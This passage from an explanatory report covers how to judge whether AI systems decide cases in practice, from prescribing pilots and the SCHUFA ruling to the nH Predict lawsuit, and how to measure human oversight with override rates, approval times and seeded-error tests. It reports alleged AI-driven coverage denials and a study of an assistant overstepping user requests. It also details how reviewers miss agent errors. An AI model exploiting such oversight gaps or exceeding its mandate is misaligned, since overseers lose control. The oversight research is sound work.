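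| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | A physician reviews every renewal | The benchmarks in its agreement |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments for the skin | Two physicians approve every prescription | At least 95% agreement and no missed safety stops, over hundreds of cases |

The October pilots all start under full human supervision, and seven months into its partnership with the state, Doctronic was still in phase 1. Nolla's system may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The fifth pilot, from Expect Fitness, covers assessments and conservative exercises and involves no drugs.

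In about a year, the state went from one company renewing prescriptions to five pilots, one of which diagnoses patients and starts treatment. In slides for the medical board, the state mentions about 40 more proposals. The Office has also taken some authority away, for example by removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list after criticism from members of the medical and pharmacy boards. Someone had to approve each of these changes, usually in a dated document, so formal authority is much easier to trace than dependence, which can grow for years without anyone deciding that it should.

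### Spending limits and "AI employees"

Inside a company, formal authority usually comes from delegation rules, which list who may approve what and up to what amount. A manager can pass on only the authority she has. If her own limit is £10,000, she cannot authorise an agent to spend £50,000, even if the payment software would let it.

Limits that work for people may not work for agents. Suppose a company lets its clerks approve any purchase up to £1,000. A clerk who places five orders a day can spend at most £5,000. An agent with the same limit could place 400 orders of £900 and spend £360,000 in a day without breaking the rule. An agent's authorisation should therefore cap its total spending as well as each purchase. It should also specify whether the agent may delegate to other agents.

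Job titles are a poor guide to what an agent may decide. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies "AI employees", agents to which an organisation has assigned a standard role. In its illustration, an agent called Heath Ledger has a job description and monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to orders and has formal authority to schedule routine invoices for payment without human involvement, but only a human manager can release the money.

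Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts, and 31% said their leaders present AI as employees or teammates. The managers came from a professional network and were disproportionately senior, so the figures may not hold for companies in general.

In an experiment, the managers then each reviewed five documents containing deliberate errors. Human resources managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. Everyone in the same field saw the same documents, but Wiles and colleagues randomly varied whether they attributed the documents to an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

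The label had no statistically significant effect across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose employers already had AI agents on their organisation charts. When the supposed author was an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool", these managers caught 16% fewer errors (a fall of 7 percentage points) and asked for further review 44% more often (a rise of 22 points). They also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system.

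This result is suggestive but very uncertain. The paper is preliminary, and the subgroup contained at most about 290 managers, divided among three labels. Organisations with agents on their charts also tend to be larger and are more often in technology or finance, so something other than the chart may explain why their managers reacted. If the effect is real, though, a company could weaken its reviews just by giving a system a job title, without granting it any new authority.

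### When the paperwork misleads

The documents can make a system look more or less independent than it is. Doctronic's agreement lets AI authorise renewals, but in phase 1 a doctor approves every one. Someone who read only the clause about AI authorisation might assume that no doctor was involved.

In phase 3 the error would be the opposite. Every renewal would carry a physician's name, but physicians would review only 5–10% of them, and only afterwards. The agreement provides for this, and in it the licensing division promises not to take action against a physician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. The Office describes every refill as "signed and approved by a licensed physician", but this includes approval through a protocol that physicians have set for the AI.

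A signature therefore isn't enough to show who has the right to decide. The assessor should find out whether the rules let an output take effect before a person has approved that particular case. If they do, the system has formal authority over the case, even if a person's name is on the decision.

### The claims assistant

The insurer's claims assistant has no formal authority, because its recommendations are only advisory.

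| Question | Answer for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Who made the grant? | Nobody |
| Which decisions does it cover? | None |
| Whose decision is it? | The insurer's, through the staff member who confirms it |
| What are its limits and expiry? | None to record, since there is no grant |
| Who can override the assistant? | The staff member, before confirming |
| How can a patient contest the result? | By appealing against the insurer's decision |

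Before accepting these answers, the assessor should check documents other than the main policy. The vendor contract might assign some decisions to the software, or a claims manager might have issued a memo letting staff skip confirmation during busy periods. If there is such a memo, the assessor should find out whether the manager had the power to change the policy. The assistant's write access to the claims system does not count as a grant of formal authority.

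She should also date her finding, because a small change in the rules could overturn it. If the insurer decided next month to let the assistant approve claims under $200 without confirmation, the assistant would have formal authority over those claims. It still couldn't deny a claim, and neither the model nor its credentials would have changed.

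## Recognising when a recommendation has become the decision

An advisory system can end up deciding cases even though nobody has given it the right to. If the insurer's staff confirm whatever the claims assistant recommends, a wrong recommendation to deny a claim has the same effect on the patient as a binding decision. The assistant would still be advisory under the policy, so an assessor has to look at how staff use it.

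### How advice becomes decisive

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an outside company, and its policy requires a loan officer to decide every application. At first the officer reads the whole file, forms a view and then looks at the score. Her view and the score usually agree, and when they differ, the score is often right. So she starts looking at the score first and reading the file only when the score surprises her, which is a sensible way to save time.

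Next, to catch favouritism, the bank asks officers to give a written reason whenever they override the score. The rule also makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. Suppose accepting a score takes 5 minutes, checking the file properly takes 30, and writing the reason for an override takes another 15.

After seeing how quickly officers accept scores, managers set a target of 60 applications in an eight-hour day. Accepting all 60 scores would take an officer 300 of her 480 minutes. Checking a file and overriding its score takes 40 minutes more than accepting it, so she has time for at most four overrides. If ten scores are wrong, at least six errors will go through, however good her judgement is. The managers might take the low override rate as proof that the scores are accurate and raise the target to 80, which leaves time for only two overrides.

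Blame also discourages disagreement. If the officer approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, her name is on the override. If she follows the score and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody finds out. Suppose a bad override would hurt her nine times as much as a good one would help her. Then overriding is worth the risk to her only if she is more than 90% sure that the score is wrong.

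Finally, the bank stops interviewing applicants and collecting payslips because officers rarely use the information. The officer now sees only a name, an amount and a score. She still has the right to disagree with the score but no grounds for doing so. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the principal's chance of being informed has fallen to almost nothing, and the officer can't raise it by trying harder.

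A bank needn't take all these steps, or in this order. The loss of independent information is probably the most serious, because without it even an officer willing to stay late or risk the blame can't tell which scores to question.

### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) in the SCHUFA case held that a company that only supplies a score can be making a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to meet commitments such as repaying a loan. It groups people with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike.

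A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96%, according to *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary by Nathan Genicot on Verfassungsblog. It outlined its method but refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, which it said were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

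OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court treats this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation makes such a decision, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

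The Court read "decision" in Article 22 broadly enough to include calculating a score. It rejected SCHUFA's position, which implied that the score was only a preparatory step and that the decision came later, when the lender refused the loan. On that view, Article 22 would not have applied to SCHUFA. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To show that the score had a significant effect, the Court relied on a factual finding by the judges in Wiesbaden that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

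The Court therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. If the score had counted only as preparation for a decision, OQ could not have obtained a proper explanation from anyone. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would not have counted as the decision-maker; the lender might have, but lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

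The Court set no threshold for "strongly", so it is unclear whether a score that leads to refusal in 70% of cases would qualify. As Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could be a decision at one bank and one factor among several at another. SCHUFA has to inform people before it processes their data, when it may not know how its clients will use the score. Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, which would be easier to apply but would also cover scores that a lender barely looks at. When assessing criticality, though, it makes sense for the answer to depend on use.

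### What lawmakers have done since

The Court of Justice of the European Union left it to the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. The judges doubted that it did, because section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act covers the use of a score but not its production. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new section 37a, which would have allowed scoring but banned the use of some data, such as home addresses and social media activity. The bill lapsed when a new parliament took office in 2025.

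In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted. The Council's first draft was the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the campaign group EDRi, welcomed what looked like the removal of changes to the article's structure.

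The Council of the EU's explanatory note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) confirms that the second draft, still under negotiation in April 2026, keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions. The draft would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for a lender to justify automated decisions, but it wouldn't change the "draws strongly" test.

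### Other legal tests of a decisive role

From 10 December 2026, Australia's Privacy Act will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The duty applies if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It doesn't ban such uses or require human review.

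The test in the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in a decision. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring and promotion, has a more concrete test. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if an employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

| Law | When an advisory system counts | What the law then requires |
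|---|---|---|
| GDPR, after SCHUFA | Someone "draws strongly" on its output | One of the three exceptions must apply |
| Australia's Privacy Act | It does something "substantially and directly related" to a decision | Disclosure in the privacy policy |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | No person is meaningfully involved | Information, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Its score is the only or weightiest criterion, or overrules other conclusions | A yearly bias audit and notice to candidates |

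These tests need different evidence. An Australian insurer with a system like the claims assistant would probably have to disclose it from the first day, even if staff checked every recommendation carefully. The UK test depends on what staff do, so the same assistant could fall outside the rule in its first year and inside it in its third. An assessor can't assume that a system found decisive under one law is decisive under another.

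### The dispute over nH Predict

In the US, patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth over nH Predict, a program whose estimates include how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It compares each patient with a database of about six million others. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) describes one of the patients in the lawsuit, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

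The plaintiffs allege that the company used the program in place of doctors to deny coverage. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's prediction. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, a 20-day prediction would leave a margin of about five hours. If it applied to an average over many patients, staff would have more room for exceptions but would still have a reason to follow the program.

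The "90% error rate" often quoted in this case is weaker evidence. The complaint bases it on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, with no information about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far lower. But many old and ill patients might not appeal even when they have a good case.

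UnitedHealth denies that the program makes these decisions. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage, but only its doctors, who number about 122, can deny it. The company says the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan for a patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care, and to help set the dates when they review whether the patient still qualifies.

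Even on this account, the program influences when someone asks whether coverage should end. A patient with a short predicted stay may face that question earlier. This could be harmless, since the coordinator has the final say on the date and only a doctor can deny coverage. It would matter much more if doctors nearly always denied the cases coordinators sent them.

Figures on denials don't settle the dispute either. Citing the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the court noted that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But the insurer adopted the contractor and the program together, so we can't tell from the increase which of them caused it. The subcommittee (2026) added in a July letter that naviHealth denied nursing home residents admission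 to skilled nursing facilities at a rate nearly 50% higher than other insurers. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023.

In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The contract claims survived because the insurer had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The *Order* of 9 March (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) then required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed the program to replace doctors' judgement, and on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff concerned. These documents would be useful to any assessor because they could show what happened to employees who disagreed with the program. The company did not have to disclose the source code.

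The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In August the two sides were still arguing over a late defence and over damages. In the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients' lawyers argue that customers overpaid for insurance because they did not get the review process they had been promised. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected customers. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

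### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

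Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Many readers learned of this through headlines such as *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which overstates the finding because the officials named over-reliance on AI as only one of several causes and the Pentagon has not published the review.

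Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon began an investigation in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, but had not released its findings by 26 November, Newsweek reported.

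Even if Petraeus is right, people may have relied too heavily on Maven. A person who approved the target after checking it against the same outdated imagery would have made the final decision but had little chance of finding the error. However, that imagery could also have misled analysts working without AI. To judge whether Maven's recommendation was decisive, one would need to know what the person who approved the strike saw, how much time they had, and whether anyone had looked at newer images.

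US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second AI check could catch errors like this one, but only if it uses sources the first system did not use.

### Following good advice

It might seem unfair to say that people who follow good advice have stopped deciding. A patient who takes the antibiotic her doctor recommends has still made a choice. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people can have good reason to accept an authority's directions if doing so helps them act on the reasons they already have. Suppose a loan officer would be right 90% of the time on her own, and the score is right 95% of the time. She would make half as many mistakes by always following the score. Pressing her to override it more often, just to show independence,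 could hurt applicants.

The officer may be neither lazy nor irresponsible in following the score, but the score is just as critical. Her one decision was to follow it, and it now determines the outcome of each application. If an update made the score wrong 20% of the time, she would pass on all of those errors until someone noticed.

Her reliance on the score is also justified only while she knows how well it has performed on similar applications and can recognise an unusual application and treat it differently. If she would keep agreeing with the score even if its advice got worse, she is deferring to it.

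### Telling justified agreement from deference

Officers who usually agree with a score may be deferring to it or reaching the same judgement independently. Suppose a bank's officers refuse 97 out of 100 applicants with low scores. The bank could ask other officers to decide the same applications without seeing the scores. If they refuse 94, the score probably changed few outcomes. If they refuse only 60, the score probably accounts for about 37 of the refusals.

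The bank would then need to find out whether those 37 refusals were correct. This is difficult because it can't see whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank could lend to some of them anyway and see how many default. If most do, the officers were right to follow the score. This test costs money, and a similar test would be unethical in some other settings, for example if it meant withholding treatment that a doctor thinks a patient needs.

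Even a good result covers only the score's past performance. To learn whether officers would notice if it got worse, the bank could run a seeded-error test, which puts known, harmless errors in front of them. Ordinary records can also help:

| Evidence | Suggests justified agreement | Suggests deference |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reviewers consult sources that the system did not supply | Reviewers see only the recommendation or the system's own summary |
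| Time | Unusual cases take longer | Every case takes the same few seconds |
| Written reasons | They mention facts about the case | They repeat the system's wording |
| Disagreement | It is more common where the system is known to be weak | It falls when the workload rises |
| Accountability | Managers examine bad agreements as well as bad overrides | Only people who override have to explain themselves |

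None of this evidence is conclusive alone. A separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second, Potter reports. Nobody can read a medical file that fast, but a quick denial might be justified if the claim exactly duplicates one the insurer has already paid. A long review time also proves little if the reviewer left the file open during lunch.

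For the claims assistant, the assessor should start by checking what staff see when they confirm a denial. If staff see only the assistant's summary of the medical records, and it leaves out an important test result, even a careful reviewer could confirm a wrong denial. Giving staff the original records would help only if they also had time to read them.

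## Measuring how much output goes unchecked

Even if the insurer's staff see the original medical records and have time to read them, they might not do so. To find out how many of the claims assistant's errors get past them, an assessor has to measure what they do. There are five main measures, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
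|---|---|---|
| Share of output with no review step | The minimum that goes unchecked | Whether anyone reads the rest |
| Override and edit rates | Whether reviewers ever disagree | Whether they disagree in the right cases |
| Time to approval | That some approvals were too quick to be reviews | That the slow ones were careful |
| Sampled re-review | Real errors that reviewers let through | Errors that the second reviewer also misses |
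| Seeded-error test | The share of known errors that reviewers stop | How reviewers handle errors unlike the planted ones |

The first three measures are easy to start with because they use records that many organisations already keep. A very bad result on one of them can be enough to show that output is going unchecked, but a good result can't rule it out.

### Output with no review step

The simplest measure is the share of output that takes effect without anyone having to confirm it. This is zero for the claims assistant, because a staff member confirms every recommendation. It is often higher for agents. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, can ask its user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these prompts. Other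 users keep the prompts but write broad rules that approve many commands in advance. An assessor will find these rules only in the settings files.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also estimated how often people are involved when its customers' own agents use tools. It found some human involvement in 87% of tool uses for the simplest tasks, but only 67% for highly complex ones. These figures are rough because Anthropic had its own model classify each tool use, and the model sometimes reported human involvement that didn't exist. But some customers may also review the results later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

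### Override and edit rates

The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers change or reject, and the approval rate is the rest. Both are easy to calculate and easy to misread. A seeded-error test, described below, finds that the insurer's staff reject 14% of the assistant's wrong recommendations. Suppose they also reject 1% of the correct ones. The table compares them with three imaginary teams that review the same 10,000 claims, of which the assistant gets 500 wrong:

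| Reviewers | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Approval rate | Wrong ones that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 500 | 0 | 95% | 0 |
| The insurer's staff | 70 | 95 | 98.35% | 430 |
| Reject 5% at random | 25 | 475 | 95% | 475 |
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 500 |

The insurer's staff miss 430 errors a month, but their approval rate is only 3.35 percentage points higher than a perfect team's. The team that rejects claims at random has the same approval rate as the perfect team, although it misses more errors than the insurer's staff.

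An override rate is much more useful when the assessor also knows the system's error rate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write and test software, recommends comparing the two, because an operator who never overrides a machine that makes errors can't be reviewing it. The assessor can also use the comparison to calculate an upper limit on the catch rate quickly, without planting any errors. The insurer's staff override 165 recommendations a month, so even if every override were right, they would catch only 165 of the 500 errors, or 33%.

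Edits are also weak evidence that reviewers have found the mistakes. In a simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). At least a fifth of the doctors therefore seem to have edited a faulty draft but left the error in.

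A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careful. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies. But the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so many of the drafts may have been unnecessary.

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which may mean, as Anthropic infers, that many of them click through by reflex. But careful users would also approve about 97% if that share of the prompts were for safe, routine commands, and Anthropic says most of them probably are. Users do push back on plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command. They may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer another approach, so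 the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

### Time to approval

To use approval times, an assessor can ask a few competent people to check some typical cases properly and note how long the fastest takes. Any approval much quicker than that probably wasn't a review. The assessor should look at the whole distribution because the average can be misleading. If a reviewer approves 90 cases in two seconds each and spends ten minutes on each of another ten, the average is about a minute per case, even though 90% of the cases got almost no attention.

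Long approval times are less informative than short ones. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI agent, planted "silent" defects, which produce no visible sign of failure. Participants who found a defect tended to have spent longer on the task. But oversight also failed among people who seemed actively engaged, and participants were often highly confident after missing a defect. Asking reviewers how carefully they check is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how carefully they check.

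### Sampled re-review

In a sampled re-review, a second person makes a fresh decision on each case in a random sample. She shouldn't see the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, or she might defer to them too. The insurer's staff approve 9,835 recommendations a month, of which 430 are wrong. A random sample of 400 approvals would contain about 17 errors. The assessor should also re-review the overrides to find out how many were justified.

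This method uses real errors, but the second reviewer makes mistakes as well. If she noticed only half of the errors, the insurer would conclude that about 215 wrong recommendations pass each month, not 430. She might also mark correct decisions as wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study in which AI models and people extracted quality measures from hospital records. When they disagreed, the human was wrong nearly half the time. A third person should therefore settle disagreements, which makes re-review slow and expensive.

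### Seeded-error tests

In a seeded-error test, the assessor plants wrong recommendations and counts how many of them staff reject. Because she already knows which recommendations are wrong, the test doesn't depend on a second fallible reviewer.

The insurer's assessor mixes 200 wrong recommendations into the normal queue, and staff reject 28 of them, a catch rate of 14%. The 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 20%. If staff catch the assistant's real errors at the same rate, they stop about 70 of the 500 each month and let 430 through, or probably between 400 and 450 given the interval.

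The number of seeded errors she needs depends on what she wants to know. These are the intervals for the same catch rate with smaller and larger tests:

| Seeded errors | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7 | 7% to 26% |
| 200 | 28 | 10% to 20% |
| 800 | 112 | 12% to 17% |

Fifty errors would have been enough to show that staff miss most of them, but measuring a small improvement takes many more. She would need about 600 errors before training and another 600 after it to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 14% to 20%.

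She should also spread the errors out over time. Adding all 200 in one month would raise the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to nearly 7%, which staff might notice, whereas adding 50 a month for four months would raise it only to about 5.5%. The errors should go to many reviewers, both new and experienced, at different times of day. If only five people received all 200, the interval in the table would be too narrow to describe the whole department.

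The planted errors should resemble the ones the system really makes, and a sampled re-review is a good source of examples. It is easy to plant too many obvious mistakes and too few omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71. Seven errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may not share this weakness, but plausibly they also find it harder to notice missing information. If the claims assistant sometimes overlooks a test result, some of the seeded recommendations should also leave one out.

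The share of errors matters as well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. In the main part, 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. People also have far more reason to distrust a system that is wrong 30% of the time than one that is wrong 5% of the time.

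**Blocking the effect.** No seeded error should reach a patient. The safest method is to use invented claims or copies of old ones, so that no real patient is waiting for the result. A separate program should keep the list of seeded claims and discard the reviewer's decisions on them before they can trigger a payment or a letter. The assessor should try this block on a few claims first, and someone should be able to stop the test at once. If she alters a recommendation on a live claim instead, she also has to make sure the patient still gets the right decision on time.

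**Not warning reviewers.** Staff should know that the insurer runs such tests, since secret tests could damage trust and may break employment rules. They shouldn't know when a test is happening or which claims are part of it. The assessor should also wait until the end of the test to tell reviewers what they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who had just seen the agent visibly fail resolved 12 of the 24 silent defects in the next task. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but they suggest that immediate feedback would briefly make reviewers more alert and distort the test.

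### Scoring the test

A catch rate can't be interpreted without a false-alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations that reviewers reject. Reviewers who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI systems that oversee other AI systems, also counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects an error and correctly identifies the problem. This separates real catches from lucky ones. The insurer could do the same by asking staff for a short reason whenever they reject a recommendation, although that would make rejecting slower.

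*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out signs of a problem from everything else on the screen. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell right from wrong from how willing they are to object. The usual measure of the ability is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the catch rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Staff who rejected claims at random would have $H = F$, so $d'$ would be 0. For the insurer's staff, $z(0.14) \approx -1.08$ and $z(0.01) \approx -2.33$, which gives $d' \approx 1.25$. They have some ability to spot errors but rarely object. If they had the same ability and were willing to reject 10% of correct recommendations, the model predicts that they would catch about 49% of the wrong ones.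 The price would be 950 needless rejections a month instead of 95.

This model assumes that staff give every claim the same attention, which may well be false. Staff who read one file in seven thoroughly and approved the rest unread would also catch about 14% of errors. They would need more time per claim, and encouraging them to object more often wouldn't help much. Approval times can help the assessor distinguish the two cases.

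### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest of these tests in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study with Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran a dangerous command.

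The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. "Auto mode", an automated check that Anthropic ran on the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that auto mode would have allowed, so adding human reviewers to the automated check would hardly have improved the result. Both would have missed the remaining 110.

People also did worse as sessions got longer. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who got through 50 prompts might have been less careful from the start. In either case, an assessor who seeded errors only at the beginning of a shift could greatly overestimate the catch rate for the whole shift.

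There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so someone whose own files were at risk might read more closely. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people might miss even more of the subtle ones. Anthropic also sells the product and published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its post gives no false-alarm rate in this experiment for either the testers or the automated check, and anyone thinking of replacing human approval with such a check would need to know those rates.

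The sample is large enough that the 95% interval for the human catch rate is about 12% to 16%. Even if people caught dangerous commands at three times this rate in their own work, they would still miss more than half of them.

### Whether experienced users stop checking

Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy gives a more favourable view of how people supervise agents. It found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

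Anthropic concludes that oversight changes form and doesn't necessarily disappear. New users approve each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This could be an improvement, since someone who isn't answering a prompt every few seconds may have more attention for where the work is heading.

But users don't always interrupt because they've caught an error. In Anthropic's breakdown of the reasons, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had already got enough help. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more interruptions, and that the default settings push beginners towards approving every action. The study covered people who had signed up within about the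 previous five months. Anyone who fitted 750 sessions into that time was a very heavy user and may, from the start, have worked differently from other users.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Researchers could help settle this with a seeded-error test, in which they show experienced users a harmless imitation of a dangerous action while auto-approval is on and count how many interrupt before it would have finished. Without such a test, we know that experienced users step in more often, but not whether they do so when an action is dangerous.

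*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers that provides some evidence against Anthropic's reading. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review when the agent asked, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. But the survey also found that 57% of developers watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, so some may be compensating in a way the survey couldn't measure.

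Half the respondents agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without looking at it closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, the figure was still 61%. An assessor therefore can't assume that people who check an agent's output also check its actions, and should measure the two separately.

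Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers check more carefully. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. All of these figures are self-reported by volunteers, and approving a familiar, low-risk command without close review can be reasonable. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do, so many teams probably couldn't calculate even an override rate.

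### Catch rates outside software

People did much better in an August 2026 experiment with everyday tasks. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant that handled email, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

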